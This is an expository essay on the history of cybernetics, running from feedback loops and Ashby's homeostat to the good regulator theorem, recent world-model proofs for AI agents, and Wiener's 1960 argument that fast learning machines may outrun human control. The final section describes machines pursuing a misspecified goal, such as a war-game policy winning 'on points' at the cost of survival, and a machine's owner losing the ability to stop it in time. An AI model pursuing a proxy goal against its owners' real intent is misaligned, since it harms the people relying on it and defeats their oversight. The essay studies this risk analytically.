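# Cybernetics and the Singularity: From Feedback Machines to Human-Machine Merger

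## Feedback, control and the beginnings of cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It began in the 1940s, when a few mathematicians, engineers and physiologists in the United States and Britain came to think that steering a ship, aiming a gun and lifting a glass of water pose much the same problem. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948), after the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the root of "governor". Some of its ideas reappear in forecasts that machines will design ever better machines, in plans to join human minds to computers, and in research on keeping AI systems under control.

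### Feedback, homeostasis and information

A system has feedback when part of its output comes back to it as input. In negative feedback, the system uses its output to reduce its distance from a target. James Watt's governor for the steam engine is an old example. When the engine speeds up, two weighted balls swing outward and close the steam valve. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction.

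A thermostat shows the arithmetic. Suppose the owner of a house sets the dial at 20°C while the room stands at 16°C. Most real thermostats just switch a boiler on and off, but a smoother device is easier to calculate with. Every ten minutes it measures the error (room temperature minus target) and removes half of it. The room goes from 16°C to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If e is the error and k is the fraction that the device removes at each step, then

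e(next) = (1 − k) × e

and with k = 0.5 the error halves every time. Now suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that the device cools a cold room and heats a warm one. The rule becomes e(next) = (1 + k) × e, and the room goes from 16°C to 14, to 11, to 6.5. That is positive feedback, and only the limits of the cooling equipment will stop it.

Negative feedback can be unstable too. With k = 2.5, the device corrects by two and a half times the error, and the room swings from 16°C to 26, to 11, to 33.5. Each correction is in the right direction but overshoots the target by more than the last. In this simple model, the error shrinks toward zero for any k between 0 and 2 and grows for any k above 2. Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat can send the temperature of a real house into "violent oscillations".

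Engineers accept that risk because feedback makes a machine less sensitive to its load. Say a motor multiplies whatever goes into it by A, and the controller subtracts λ times the output from the original input X. The motor then receives Y = X − λAY, so Y = X/(1 + λA), and the output is

AY = X × A/(1 + λA).

With A = 100 and λ = 0.1, the system multiplies its input by A/(1 + λA), or about 9.1. If the motor loses half its strength, so that A = 50, this falls only to about 8.3. But the system becomes unstable as λA approaches −1, because the denominator approaches zero. Motors respond with a delay, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late has the wrong sign. A loop that steadies a machine against slow changes may therefore shake it to pieces at some higher frequency.

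Living bodies are full of such loops. The physiologist Walter Cannon used the word homeostasis for the way the body keeps its internal conditions within narrow limits. Wiener noted that a change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and that a person could hardly survive a permanent change of five degrees.

The wire from a thermostat carries a signal, but almost none of the heat that it controls. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of the field, treats this as the decisive step, in which information goes round the circuit and energy is immaterial. Wiener, Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories and the statistician R. A. Fisher each found a way to measure information at about the same time. It takes one unit to decide between two equally probable alternatives. Picking one of eight equally likely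 messages takes three units, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and picking one of n takes log₂ n. A message that the receiver could have predicted with certainty carries no information. The measure does not account for what a message means, an omission that later bothered several psychologists and linguists.

### From gunnery to purpose

Wiener came to feedback through war work. In September 1940, as Najafi and Galison recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and volunteered. He was soon working on an anti-aircraft predictor. Aircraft had become so fast relative to shells that a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Extending the plane's course in a straight line works tolerably until the first shell bursts and the pilot starts to dodge. But the pilot cannot dodge freely, because too sharp a turn will knock him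 unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to do what he was trained to do. His path is therefore irregular but can be described statistically.

Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow first designed predictors that could follow a smooth curve as closely as they liked. The better these did on smooth curves, the more violently a small irregularity set them oscillating. Their way out was to stop looking for a predictor that suited every path. If f(t) is the plane's position at time t, and the shell needs h seconds, they looked for the weights a(τ) on past positions that minimize the average of

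( f(t + h) − ∫₀^∞ a(τ) f(t − τ) dτ )²

given the statistics of the path. The integral starts at zero because the machine has only the past to work with.

The project had little success as a weapon. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for curved paths, although the government used the mathematics for smoothing data. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the project unsuccessful but credits it with leading Wiener to think about purposeful behavior in terms of negative feedback.

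The link was the human beings at both ends of the gun. A person picking up a pencil does not order particular muscles to contract, but wills the result, and the remaining distance between hand and pencil shrinks. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if the nervous system works by correcting errors, one that corrects too strongly ought to behave like the house with k = 2.5. They asked the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, whether any patients did this. He immediately answered that patients with purpose tremor did. In this condition, which often results from injury to the cerebellum, the patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

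Wiener took this as a most significant confirmation. The two men had worked out the symptom before they heard of it, which lends their idea some support, though two things can oscillate alike for different reasons. In 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth ran a stricter test, loading a thigh muscle in cats until a tap made it contract rhythmically. They used engineers' methods for unstable control systems to calculate a rate of about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 and mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, but the calculation worked only on a logarithmic scale of nerve impulses, and he was still seeking confirmation when he wrote.

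In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make the term "teleology" respectable again. Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to put the cause after the effect. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the term to the philosopher Christian Wolff in 1728.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rescues the concept of teleology by classifying behavior, which it defines as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behavior is active if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's motion is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no such final condition. Purposeful behavior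 is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but too fast for correction, whereas a target-seeking torpedo's behavior is teleological. Teleological behavior is thus "synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feed-back". This definition does not require future events to cause present ones, because the behavior is guided by the current error, the difference between the thing's present state and its goal.

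This analysis studies things from the outside, by their input and output, which is why it could cover both torpedoes and people. Wiener later called an object studied this way a black box, meaning a device that performs a definite operation on its input but whose inner structure may be unknown. Pickering says the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. That is right about behavior but a little strong otherwise, because Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that the study of inner workings reveals "deep differences" between organisms and machines.

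The obvious objection to the 1943 scheme is that it gives a thermostat a purpose, since the thermostat supplies energy through the boiler, has a goal, and is governed by the error. The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), complained that the definitions were too broad, because a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it. He also restated negative feedback as the case where the effects of a thing's behavior act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. By that wording, even a marble in a bowl seems purposeful, since it rolls back when pushed. The 1943 scheme can exclude the marble because the push supplied all the energy, which makes the marble's behavior passive. The scheme still includes the thermostat, and its inventors, who called servomechanisms "intrinsically purposeful", probably had no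 wish to exclude it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) grounds the concept of purpose in our awareness of voluntary activity, but then defines purpose without reference to awareness. A thermostat therefore satisfies the definition while lacking the awareness that made purpose seem real in the first place. The definition is perhaps best accepted as a minimal one. It lets an engineer test for purpose by disturbing a device and watching whether it corrects itself, but it leaves open whose purpose it is. In the thermostat's case, the owner chose 20°C. Some later descriptions are less careful. Farman writes in *Transhumanism* (2022) that on the cybernetic view a thermostat "could be thought of as self-aware, on some level", but the 1943 argument doesn't support that.

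### The Macy conferences and the Ratio Club

The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the 1943 article "the first great paper on cybernetics" in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. She knew its ideas from meetings as well as from print. Rosenblueth had presented them at a Josiah Macy Foundation meeting in New York in 1942, and between March 1946 and April 1953 the foundation funded ten conferences on feedback in biological and social systems. *The Macy Conferences*, a summary by the American Society for Cybernetics, lists the participants. Warren McCulloch, who with the young logician Walter Pitts had modelled nerve cells as logical switches, chaired the conferences. At the first, the mathematician and computer designer John von Neumann described the new digital computers, and Wiener described self-regulating machines. Mead and her fellow anthropologist Gregory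 Bateson belonged to the core group from the start.

Heinz von Foerster, recently arrived from Vienna, joined the conferences in 1949 and became editor of the proceedings, allegedly so that he could practice his English. He thought the conference title was too long and proposed replacing it with Wiener's word, "cybernetics", and the group agreed enthusiastically. Umpleby writes in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008) that only the last five conferences left written proceedings, so historians rely largely on notes and memory for the early ones.

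The meetings did not produce a unified science. Mathematicians and physiologists kept attacking the psychoanalysts for vagueness, and the geneticist Max Delbrück, who came once, remembered the meeting as "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Wiener and von Neumann had stopped attending by 1951. Wiener also disappointed Mead and Bateson, who wanted him to turn to social problems. He thought social conditions did not stay constant long enough for the statistics to support the mathematics. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard warned the group about inflated claims, after magazines had begun to present the group as leading an imminent fusion of man and machine. In his closing summary, McCulloch claimed only that the members had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

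Britain had its own cybernetics circle, which was smaller and less formal. In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital in London, proposed a dining club for people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". It became the Ratio Club, and Husbands and Holland count twenty-one members in *The Ratio Club*. Bates barred professors in case their rank inhibited argument. The club first met on 14 September 1949, with McCulloch as guest speaker, who disappointed most of the members. It continued until 1955 and held a reunion in 1958.

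Four members of the Ratio Club matter most for what came later. W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist who had just finished the homeostat, a machine that restored its own stability. W. Grey Walter studied brain waves and built small mobile robots called tortoises. Alan Turing, whose theory underlay the digital computer, spoke to the club in December 1950 on educating such a machine. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistician in wartime codebreaking, spoke in 1953 on rational judgment. The British did not regard themselves as Wiener's pupils, with some reason. Husbands and Holland credit Ashby with proposing in 1940, three years before the American paper, that the nervous system corrects itself through negative feedback.

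The main concepts that these people and their successors introduced came in roughly this order:

- 1943: purpose as behavior under the control of negative feedback.
- 1948: cybernetics, as the name of the field.
- 1952: ultrastability, in Ashby's *Design for a Brain*: a system's capacity to change its own settings until its vital variables are back within limits.
- 1956: Ashby's law of requisite variety, on how many different responses a regulator needs, and his intelligence amplifier, a machine that selects among more possibilities than its designer did.
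- 1960: the cyborg, an organism with devices built into its self-regulation.
- 1965: Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines.
- Late 1960s onward: second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in what it describes.
- 1970: the good regulator theorem, on regulators as models of what they regulate.
- Early 1970s: autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own parts and boundary.
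- 1977: Valentin Turchin's metasystem transition, the appearance of a new level of control over systems that have joined together.
- 1993: the singularity as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge described it, an intelligence explosion past which nobody can predict the future.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits, including aging and death. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI. It includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

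## Ashby on adaptation, variety and regulation

A thermostat with crossed wires cannot correct itself, because its feedback loop changes the temperature, not the wiring. Animals recover from faults of roughly this kind, and W. Ross Ashby wanted a purely mechanical explanation of how. He built a machine that changes its own connections at random until it becomes stable.

### The homeostat and ultrastability

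Ashby completed this machine, the homeostat, in 1948 and gave a full account of it in *Design for a Brain*. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The machine's task is to keep all four magnets near their central positions, and it works as follows:

1. Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The wire picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position, so the unit sends out a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from the center.
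2. Each unit sends its current to the other three and also back to itself. The currents flow through coils that push the receiving magnet to one side or the other.
3. On its way to a coil, each current passes through one component that fixes its direction and another that fixes its strength. These settings determine whether the four magnets come to rest at the center or run away from it faster and faster.
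4. If a magnet swings about 45° from the center, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to its next position. This replaces the unit's settings with others that Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping at regular intervals until the magnet comes back.

Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby printed that figure in 1952, and his "about 300,000" in 1956 looks like a loose rounding. He noted that the values on the switches were not all different, so the machine presumably has somewhat fewer distinct behaviors than combinations.

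In the simplest trial, Ashby connected one unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that it pushed its magnet away from the center. The magnet crossed the limit, the switch moved, and the first new value happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three values failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In a later test, which he had not thought of when he built the machine, he tied two magnets together with a light glass fiber. This made the machine unstable until it reached a new setting. When he removed the fiber, the machine became unstable again, so the new setting was stable only with the fiber in place. He also trained the homeostat by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position whenever magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1. After two such punishments, magnet 2 moved the opposite way.

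Ashby called this capacity ultrastability, and it requires two feedback loops. A fast loop corrects everyday disturbances. A slower loop changes the fast loop's settings when an essential variable, such as body temperature, goes outside the limits within which the organism can survive. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on Ashby, matches the fast loop to frequent small disturbances to the variables and the slower loop to occasional lasting changes in the conditions under which they interact.

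The earlier thermostat settles for any k between 0 and 2, but crossing its wires amounts to setting k = −0.5. A second loop could correct this by drawing a new k at random between −3 and 3 whenever the room is more than 10°C from its target. If the room starts 4°C too cold, the miswired thermostat pushes it past that limit in three steps, which triggers the second loop. A third of the possible values are stable, so the loop needs three draws on average, provided it waits long enough after each draw for the new value to take effect.

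Ashby compared his machine with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase every roll and keep doing so to the end, but a mechanic could connect an ultrastable one at random. This reduces the designer's work. Ashby estimated that stabilizing a system of a thousand variables takes at least a thousand correct adjustments, while an ultrastable system needs a specification of only about six items. This was a step toward his later intelligence amplifier.

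The drawback is that this takes time. If 20 units each have an even chance of landing on a good setting, and all must do so at once, the machine will need about a million trials on average, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Real units interact, so this is only an illustration, but in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and also found that adding units lengthened the time taken.

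Ashby went further and argued that living organisms must be ultrastable. One of his examples was Stentor, a single-celled pond animal. When an experimenter released a cloud of carmine grains over it, it first bent aside, then reversed the water current, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam off. Ashby reasoned that if an animal behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, something inside it must have changed value and then held steady. This is hard to dispute for a deterministic system. But he also assumed that the animal adapts by trial and error, with each trial different from the last but no better, and from that assumption ultrastability follows almost by definition. Stentor fits the assumption poorly, because it usually goes through its reactions in the same order, starting with the least demanding, which looks more like an inherited routine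 than a random search.

### The law of requisite variety

Resetting cannot help a machine that has no suitable response. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asked how many responses a regulator needs, and modelled regulation as a game played on a table whose rows are disturbances and whose columns are responses. A disturbance, D, determines the row. The regulator, R, then chooses a column based on that row, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome, O. Ashby added the condition that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes.

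Suppose the weather would leave a room anywhere from 0 to 11 degrees above its target, in whole degrees, and a cooler can remove 0, 1 or 2 degrees. There are 12 disturbances and 3 responses. The condition holds, because taking the same amount from two different temperatures leaves two different temperatures. Each outcome can therefore occur at most once under each response, so it can cover at most three disturbances. Twelve disturbances need at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. The cooler can reach that minimum:

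| Degrees above target without cooling | Degrees removed | Final degrees above target |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2 | 6 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 2 | 9 |

This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby's slogan for it was "only variety can destroy variety". Variety is often easier to handle as a logarithm. Twelve equally likely disturbances carry log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits and three equally likely responses carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Let H stand for entropy, Shannon's measure of how uncertain a variable is. The general form is then

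H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The proof takes one line. Write H(D|R) for the uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows R. The condition on columns becomes H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R): with the response fixed, outcomes vary at least as much as disturbances. Then

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R) ≤ H(R) + H(O).

Rearranging gives H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D). The last term is the randomness in the regulator's response to a given disturbance. It is never negative, so it can only raise the minimum of H(O).

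The condition matters because the surroundings often absorb disturbances by themselves. Ashby's example was the tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without any response. He contrasted it with a fencer who wears no armor and must parry each thrust. If thick walls allowed each outcome to occur twice in a column, the 12 disturbances could produce as few as 12/(3 × 2) = 2 outcomes. In the logarithmic form, Ashby subtracts a further constant, K, for this passive absorption.

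Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and he was right, because it concerns possible arrangements of a table. Experiment is needed to test whether a real situation fits the table. The law also gives only a minimum, since a regulator may have plenty of responses that are all useless. And it counts outcomes without regard to whether anyone wants them. On a day that would leave the room 9 degrees too warm, the cooler in the table removes nothing because that keeps the number of outcomes down, although the owner would much rather have 7. Ashby dealt with this separately by requiring a successful regulator to keep outcomes within an acceptable set.

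*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies both of Ashby's ideas to agents built on large general-purpose AI models. It presents ultrastability as a design with two levels of feedback, and it takes the law of requisite variety to mean that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralize all disturbances. This claim is too strong without Ashby's condition. Any software agent's environment has vastly more states than the agent, but most differences between those states don't affect the task.

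### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's last major result came in a paper with the engineer Roger Conant, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The two set out to show that anyone who designs a regulator has to make a model, whether or not they mean to. They were mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. A thermostat responds to an error, so some error must occur before it acts. By contrast, when an icy draft reaches a cow's skin, the cow's body produces heat before its blood has cooled, and its temperature may even rise at first.

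In their setup, S is the state of the system, which varies with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. A regulator is a rule p(R|S) that gives the probability of each response in each state. It is optimal if it minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes.

Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example with three equally likely system states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome z₁. In the third, it produces z₁ or z₃ with equal probability. Overall, z₁ has probability 5/6 and z₃ has 1/6, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces z₁ in the third state too, the entropy falls to zero. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so an optimal regulator never lets one state of the system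 lead to two different outcomes.

It might still toss a coin between two responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. What remains is a regulator with exactly one response to each state of the system, so that

R = h(S)

for some function h. That is the whole theorem. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h", and they concluded that the brain must model its environment.

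The title overstates the theorem. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators, the unnecessarily complex ones, are not models, so "every" is wrong by their own account. Their abstract calls the regulator "isomorphic" with the system, which would normally mean a one-to-one match, but h can lump many states together, or even all of them. If one response happens to be best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response satisfies the theorem, and Harwood thinks it makes no sense to regard it as a model of anything. Ashby had seen the difficulty by 1956, when he defined a model through simplified versions that two systems share. The crudest simplification merges all of a system's states into one. He then set his readers an exercise: "To what degree is the Rock of Gibraltar a model of the brain?"

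"Good" is just as weak, because it requires low entropy in the outcomes, not desirable outcomes. A thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F has a very low outcome entropy. A commenter on a later critique imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tried to clear them would succeed only some of the time, so it would minimize entropy by doing nothing and letting the streets fill. Another commenter replied that "good" here means good at keeping things regular, which is fair to the mathematics but does little to support the conclusion about brains.

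The critique comes from John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. His most damaging point is that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to S, so the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system from the start and does not need to work anything out. A regulator that merely copied S would count as a model. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result "correct but trivial". Harwood is kinder and considers it a neat theorem about random variables that has little to do with models.

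### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first gives the regulator evidence, X, instead of the state S, and has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for S, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it had calculated the probabilities of S given X and then discarded X. Harwood later proved a similar result for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but also points out that such theorems describe a regulator's behavior and not its internal structure; a regulator that looked up its responses in a long list would behave in the same way.

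Wentworth adds a memory to give the regulator an internal state. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and loses X. Later it receives more information, Y, and must choose its response using only M and Y.

Suppose a device reads a barometer in the evening, and the next morning someone offers it a bet on rain. If the odds are always even, M needs only one bit, which records whether the chance of rain is above 50%. If any odds may come up, M has to preserve the exact chance of rain. A device that stored the same summary for a 60% chance and a 70% chance would choose wrongly in one of the two cases when offered a bet worth taking only above 65%. If M must also use as little storage as possible, it will preserve nothing else, since two barometer readings that imply the same chance call for the same bets.

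The general proof has the same two halves, and it needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two portions, and the regulator must carry something over from the earlier to the later.
- It stores as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The later information can pose enough different problems. For any two different sets of probabilities for S, at least one value of Y must make different responses optimal.

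Under these conditions M is equivalent to the probabilities of S given X, however the regulator encodes them, so it deserves to be called a model much more than h does. But no real machine meets the conditions exactly. Trained neural networks are not exactly optimal, and they do not store the bare minimum. Readers of the post still applied the theorem to such networks in the comments, treating the training data as X and the weights as M. One acknowledged that the fourth condition might fail in practice, and suggested that a network would then store information about the aspects of the world that its training had made relevant. This reading is sensible, but the theorem does not prove it.

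### What the theorems support in AI research

In current AI research, a world model is an internal model that an agent can use to try out courses of action before it acts. Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof does not support the claim that capable agents must have one, although authors often cite it for that claim. Several newer proofs support a version of the claim for agents that do well at a wide range of tasks.

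*Business World Model* (2026) traces part of the idea's ancestry to cybernetics and says that the title of the 1970 paper neatly summarizes it. The title does summarize the idea, but the proof doesn't involve predicting outcomes or trying out actions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. That is sound advice in a complicated environment, but Conant and Ashby did not prove it. By contrast, *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system, which agents with memory and a partial view do not have.

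*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) builds on the theorem more ambitiously. It describes a good regulator as standing in a one-to-one relation to its system, which the proof does not establish. It also interprets the law of requisite variety as requiring the regulator and its system to have similar variety, and warns that a regulator with many more states than its system will regulate badly. Ashby's law sets a minimum for the regulator's variety but no maximum. There may be practical reasons to keep a world model small, but they do not follow from this law.

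The newer proofs start from an agent's performance, measured by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts, Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent with low regret across many altered versions of its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In 2025 Richens and colleagues showed something similar for agents that pursue many multi-step goals in one fixed environment.

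*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows how such a proof can work. Before attempting the same action n times from the same state, an agent must commit to a prediction that either at most k attempts will succeed or more than k will. Suppose n is 100 and the action succeeds 70% of the time. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it. An observer can infer the probability of success by varying k and seeing where the agent switches, so the agent must contain that information.

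Nayebi needs only low average regret, and the agent may act partly at random. Say one prediction has a 75% chance of being right and the other 25%. An agent that picks the worse one a tenth of the time succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.75, a regret of about 6.7%. Low regret thus limits how often the agent can bet the wrong way whenever the difference is large. For one choice of constants, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

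1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. With n = 100 and 5% regret, the first two terms come to about 0.25, which is a poor model. With n = 10,000 they come to about 0.09. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) likewise finds an error that falls in proportion to 1/√n for agents that act partly at random.

With n = 1 the argument shows almost nothing. Nayebi identifies this as the classic pitfall of the good regulator theorem, because a constant response can be good enough for immediate control and fails only when a task requires several coordinated steps. More generally, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent keeps track of differences its tasks never test. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study an agent that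 is optimal for just one reward and calculate how much information its policy carries about its environment, which is only part of the total. So an AI system that performs well on many long tasks probably contains a good deal of information about how its world works, but a narrow one may contain very little, even if it performs reliably.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but drop the idea that the model belongs to the regulator alone. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment that the two never leave once in it. An observer can then assign beliefs to the agent. If, within that set, a heater is on only when the room is between 19°C and 21°C, the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is in that range.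 Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent receives new input.

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues holds for every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single "belief" never changes, and they advise against taking it seriously. The description is informative for a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) overlooks this difference. It rightly denies that the good regulator theorem shows machines to be conscious, but it "grants entirely" that regulation needs internal models. Its example is a thermostat that contains a model of room temperature, though the thermostat has a model only in the sense that a doorstop does.

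## Wiener's warning about machines that pursue the wrong goal

Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem concern how steadily a regulator holds its outcomes. Someone else has to choose those outcomes, and by 1960 Wiener had come to think this step was dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article that grew out of a lecture in Chicago the previous December, he argued that a fast learning machine with a slightly wrong goal could ruin its owners before they understood what it was doing. AI safety researchers rediscovered the article decades later.

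### The argument of 1960

Wiener wanted to refute the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Those who believed this dismissed the English novelist Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener answered that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas the newer ones did some thinking and communicating.

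Wiener began with the premise that learning machines can exceed their designers. His evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. A simple program of this kind scores every legal move on a few features, such as how many squares it controls, how freely it lets the pieces move and how many pieces it wins. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the weights are 5, 2 and 1. A move that scores 2, 0 and 0 totals 10, and a move that scores 1, 1 and 2 totals 9, so the program plays the first. If the weights change to 4, 3 and 2, the totals become 8 and 11, and it plays the second.

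A learning program changes the weights itself, using the record of games won and lost. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, set two copies of his program against each other. One adjusted its weights as it played, while the other kept its weights fixed. If the adjusting copy won, the other copy adopted its weights. If the adjusting copy lost, Samuel's procedure changed its weights at random and the two played again.

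Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them, and so had escaped those people's "completely effective control". This was a modest achievement, since good amateurs found Samuel's program "tricky but beatable". The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* recounts that it won one publicized game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whose reputation rested mainly on beating local players, and lost all eight games in 1966 against the two contenders for the world championship. But a single program that beats its author with moves he did not foresee is enough to show that the author's knowledge does not limit the machine's play. Wiener still expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, though he thought that level would keep rising.

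Wiener's next premise was that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but not necessarily in time to matter. A machine can finish before its operator understands what it is doing, even if it is no more intelligent than the operator. He compared the operator to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

Speed matters because human control is a feedback process. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because his brain does not receive signals about his body's position. Similarly, a machine's owner may have a switch to stop it but lack the information he needs to know when to use it. Wiener imagined the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

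If the plant makes 100,000 unwanted bottles a month and six months pass before the owner finds out, he ends up with 600,000 of them. A plant ten times as fast would leave him with six million, unless he also found out in a tenth of the time.

The last premise is that a machine pursues the goal people gave it, even if they meant something else. Wiener illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a magic talisman for £200. Soon afterward, an official from the factory where his son works reports that machinery has killed the son and offers the family £200 in consolation. Wiener's more serious case was nuclear war. Nobody can train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Its designers would have to use a war game, and if the rules of the game did not match what the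 country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed national survival.

Wiener's best-known conclusion from these premises was that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The danger requires both a wrong goal and an inability to stop the machine. An owner who can see the machine going wrong and stop it limits the harm, and there is no harm to prevent if the goal is exactly right. The machine need not be very intelligent, as the bottle factory shows, though great intelligence makes both failures more likely.

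Wiener's comparison with slavery is weaker. He wrote that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman owners. But those slaves had wishes of their own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would. The argument is better when based on dependence, because a master who relies on advice he cannot check is in his adviser's power, even if the adviser wants nothing for himself. I. J. Good's later proviso that a machine of superhuman intelligence be docile enough to tell people how to control it depends on intelligence and subservience being compatible.

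Wiener ends the article by arguing that trouble arises whenever two partners work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Science develops over generations, so a single scientist sees only a small part of what the work will lead to. Wiener concludes that people should not assume that the faster they put new powers to use, the better.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel disagreed, even though he had lost to his own program. He replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the central passage. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, except when it malfunctions. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise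 must either believe in magic or regard human will as an illusion.

Much of this is true. Samuel wrote the rules for changing the weights, and his program followed them, but that doesn't mean he knew what the weights would be. Someone who multiplies two twenty-digit numbers on a calculator has entered everything that determines the answer, but still has to read the display to learn it.

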